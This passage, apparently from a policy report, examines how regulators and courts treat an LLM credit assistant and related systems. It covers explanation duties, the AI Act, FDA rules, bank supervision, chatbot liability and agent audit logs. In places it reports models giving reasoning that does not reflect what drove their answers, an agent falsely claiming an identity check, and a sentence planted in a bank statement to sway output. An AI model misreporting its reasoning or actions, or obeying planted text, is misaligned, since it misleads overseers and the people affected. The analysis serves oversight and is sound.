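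| | One missed payment | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt share of 38% | 4 | 7 |
| Debt share of 30% | 9 | 93 |

Either fact is enough for a refusal, so changing only one makes almost no difference, and a lender that tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that she would probably have got the loan with a lower debt share and no missed payments, but not that a lower debt share alone would have been enough.

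At 3,300 output tokens each, these 400 runs would use about 1.3 million. A lender could afford that for a disputed case but might not want to do it for every refusal. As with any counterfactual test, the lender would learn nothing about the effect of facts it did not vary.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to make a decision that has significant adverse effects on a person. That person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Unlike the GDPR provisions, Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes with the system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right.

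The lender can describe the assistant's role from its own records, which show that the assistant read the file and recommended refusal, and that an officer agreed. If the officer relied on the recommendation, the main elements of the decision are harder to explain, because the lender then has the same problem as under Regulation B.

### Accuracy and human oversight under the AI Act

Systems for assessing credit or choosing job candidates are also subject to the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028.

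Most of the technical duties under the Act fall on the system's "provider". A company can become the provider by turning a general-purpose model into a high-risk system. The lender may therefore be the provider even though it rents its model, because it turned that model into a credit assistant.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It sets no minimum score, but the provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. The system must also withstand attempts by outsiders to change its output, which would include planting a sentence in a bank statement.

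Well-tested prompts, reasoning templates and guardrails can help a system meet Article 15, but the evidence has to come from tests of the whole system, not from the developer's scores for the model alone.

Article 14 requires the system's design to let people oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Under the article, they should also be aware of automation bias. A separate provision requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

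A log showing that an officer clicked "approve" on every recommendation is not evidence that she read the files. The share of recommendations she overturns is not much better evidence, because a rate of 1% could mean either that the assistant is very accurate or that she isn't reading the files. The test with planted errors described earlier can be used to distinguish the two. Awareness of automation bias is not enough to prevent it, as the trial with AI-trained doctors showed.

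### Independent review by a clinician

In the US, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. The statute that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces sets four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information such as a patient's record, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

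The FDA issued final guidance on this exemption in January 2026. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, the guidance separates software that supports professionals from software that needs regulation as a device. A chatbot that advises patients directly fails the third condition, however well it explains its advice.

A chain of thought is more useful here than in lending, because a clinician needs reasons she can check, while a lender needs the reasons that decided the case. Suppose a model recommends a lower dose and cites a kidney test and a dosing guideline. The clinician can look up both, and if they justify the lower dose, she has a good basis for prescribing it, even if the model reached its answer some other way.

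But the chain of thought does not guarantee an independent review. The model may have overlooked a drug allergy, and nothing in the text would prompt the doctor to check for one. Bürger and colleagues' diagnosis test also showed that a patient's sex can influence an answer without being mentioned in the chain of thought. Better evidence would include links to the passages the software used, a list of the patient data it read and the data it needed but lacked, and the results of tests in which clinicians were given wrong recommendations. A warning that "a clinician must verify this output" does little to help the clinician review it if the software does not show what to verify.

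Software outside the exemption may need FDA review before it reaches the market. In August 2026, the FDA opened a discussion of how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Validation and monitoring in banks

For 15 years, US banks followed supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7 when they tested and monitored their models. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the main ideas. Banks should still check that a model's design is sound, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor it in use. People with enough expertise, independence and influence to bring about change should also challenge the model.

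The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets and creates no enforceable standards. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

The exclusion has an odd result for a bank that combines a language model with other tools. The guidance covers a complex credit score based on statistics. It excludes the few lines of code that divide £950 by £2,500, because they are simple arithmetic, and it also excludes the language model that reads the bank statements, although that is the hardest part to test. Under the guidance, the bank's own risk management should still cover whatever is excluded.

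The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as more advanced systems. The OCC (2026) bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can make payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

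The framework sorts uses into four illustrative risk tiers. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the tier below. The lender's assistant would probably move up a tier if the lender removed the loan officer. The ranking depends partly on whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for legal duties such as explaining a refusal of credit. An examiner who accepted a chain of thought as that rationale without further tests would be relying on the model's own account.

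The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It does show what examiners may ask about. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may be insufficient when outputs vary or when a vendor changes its model. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that the bank also remains accountable for a model it gets from a vendor, even when the model is hidden inside another vendor's product.

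By June 2026, US bank examiners were already asking about guardrails, human oversight and "kill switches" for AI in lending and other high-risk areas, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, US regulators were also asking whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents, according to the Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

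The fixed test set described earlier would cover much of this. Comparing outputs with real outcomes is harder, because the lender eventually learns whether approved borrowers repay but never whether refused applicants would have. An assistant that refuses many good applicants could therefore have an excellent repayment record. The lender would need another comparison, such as having experienced officers decide a sample of refused files without seeing the assistant's recommendation.

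### Responsibility for what a chatbot says

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had told a customer that he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline's policy required him to apply before travelling. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

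The ruling does not bind US courts, as an analysis on Mondaq stresses. The tribunal needed hardly any law specific to AI. It treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and applied ordinary rules about careless statements.

Disclaimers may help in some cases. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host faced an embezzlement claim. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned about errors and the journalist did not believe the statement. A logged-in borrower who asks her own bank's assistant about a fee has far more reason to believe the answer. The Mondaq analysis suggests that a general warning may count for less in that setting.

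A bank whose chatbot has a low error rate can still face claims from the customers it misinforms. If the chatbot answers 50,000 questions a month about fees and gets 0.2% wrong, it gives 100 wrong answers. A guardrail that catches 90% of those errors still leaves 10. Good test records could help the bank argue that it took reasonable care, which the tribunal found Air Canada had failed to take. But for fees, it is safer to have ordinary code insert the figure from the bank's price list.

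US banks must also avoid unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. The OCC mentions invented statements about fees, rates and account status in its framework, and suggests limiting what a system may tell customers, adding checks in higher-impact situations and correcting errors quickly.

A chatbot can also cause legal trouble without making a false statement. If a customer writes "that transfer was not mine", the message may start a formal process under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments. An oral notice can be enough. For credit cards, Regulation Z generally requires a written notice to a particular address within 60 days. A chatbot that only expresses sympathy could let the deadline pass.

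An output filter would pass that reply because it contains nothing wrong. The bank needs an input guardrail that recognises disputes and sends them to the right department. The bank should set the guardrail's threshold low, because missing a dispute could cost the customer her money.

### Records of what an agent did

When a model acts over many steps, regulators and courts may need to know exactly what happened. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists missing audit trails among the main failures of agent systems. It also lists reasoning that does not reflect the actual computation. A chain of thought can have this flaw, so it is a poor substitute for an audit trail.

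For this purpose, a record kept by ordinary software is stronger evidence than a chain of thought. Suppose an agent changes a customer's bank details and then sends a payment. Its chain of thought may include "the customer's identity has been confirmed". The software's record shows whether the agent called the identity-checking service, what the service returned, and who approved the payment. If there was no call, the investigator can tell that the claim is false without interpreting the model's reasoning.

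The OCC's framework also considers whether records are good enough to reconstruct significant actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. The other National Law Review article advises banks to keep the inputs, sources, tool calls, approvals, overrides and system changes. This list is the law firm's advice, not the OCC's wording, but it describes what an investigator would need. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must generally keep those logs for at least six months.

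Such a record shows what the agent did but not why. For example, the log may show that the assistant read the credit report, the bank statements and the postcode before recommending refusal, but not which of them affected the recommendation. A log therefore can't supply the reasons that Regulation B requires.

A lender can run a counterfactual test, in which it runs the same file again with one fact changed, if it has kept the full input, the retrieved documents, the settings and the model version. Without these records, it can only test a reconstruction. The test also depends on the provider still offering the old version, so the lender should negotiate how long that version will remain available.

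The lender should also keep the chain of thought, if its provider supplies it. A mention of an applicant's religion there would be a good reason to investigate, although the absence of one would prove little. These records contain sensitive personal data, so the lender also has to restrict access to them and delete them when the law no longer requires them.

### The duties applied to the loan assistant

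| Duty | Control offered as evidence | Is it enough? | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the principal reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | Reasons drafted by the assistant | No, because they may not have driven the decision | A scorecard, or reasons recorded by an officer who decided for herself |
| Give meaningful information about the decision (GDPR, AI Act Article 86) | Chain of thought or a summary | No | A plain account of the procedure, with tested changes to the person's data |
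| Be accurate and robust (AI Act Article 15) | Prompts, templates and guardrails | Partly, for the version tested | Tests of the whole system on realistic files and attacks |
| Allow effective human oversight (AI Act Article 14) | An officer's approval | Only if she catches errors | Planted errors, with enough time and authority to correct them |
| Let a clinician review the basis (FDA exemption) | Written reasoning | Partly, because she can check the steps but not see omissions | Sources, the patient data used, and tests with wrong advice |
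| Validate and monitor (bank supervision) | The developer's scores or a single test before launch | No | The bank's own tests after every change, and checks on refused files |
| Give customers correct information (*Moffatt*, US consumer law) | A disclaimer or output filter | Partly | Figures inserted by code, and disputes sent to staff |
| Account for an agent's actions (OCC framework, AI Act) | Chain of thought | No | Software records of inputs, tool calls and approvals |

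As designed, the loan assistant does worst on the duty in the first row. It recommends a decision and also drafts the reasons, so the lender has no independent source to check those reasons against. Better prompts would not fix this. An output guardrail could confirm that the letter gives a permitted reason, but not that the reason is true.

The lender could meet the duty by using the language model only to extract the figures and letting the scorecard decide. Suppose the lender also sends every score between 55 and 65, including this applicant's 58, to an officer. If the officer refuses the loan, the CFPB's commentary requires the lender to give reasons from both the scorecard and the officer's assessment. The letter might then cite the missed payment from the scorecard and irregular income that the officer noticed in the bank statements. The model could still draft the letter, with code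 checking that it contains exactly those two reasons.

The officer should compare the extracted figures with the documents, because if a payment were misread, the explanation would accurately describe how the decision was made but the decision would be wrong. The lender's system may also still count as high-risk under the AI Act, since the language model supplies the figures for a credit assessment.
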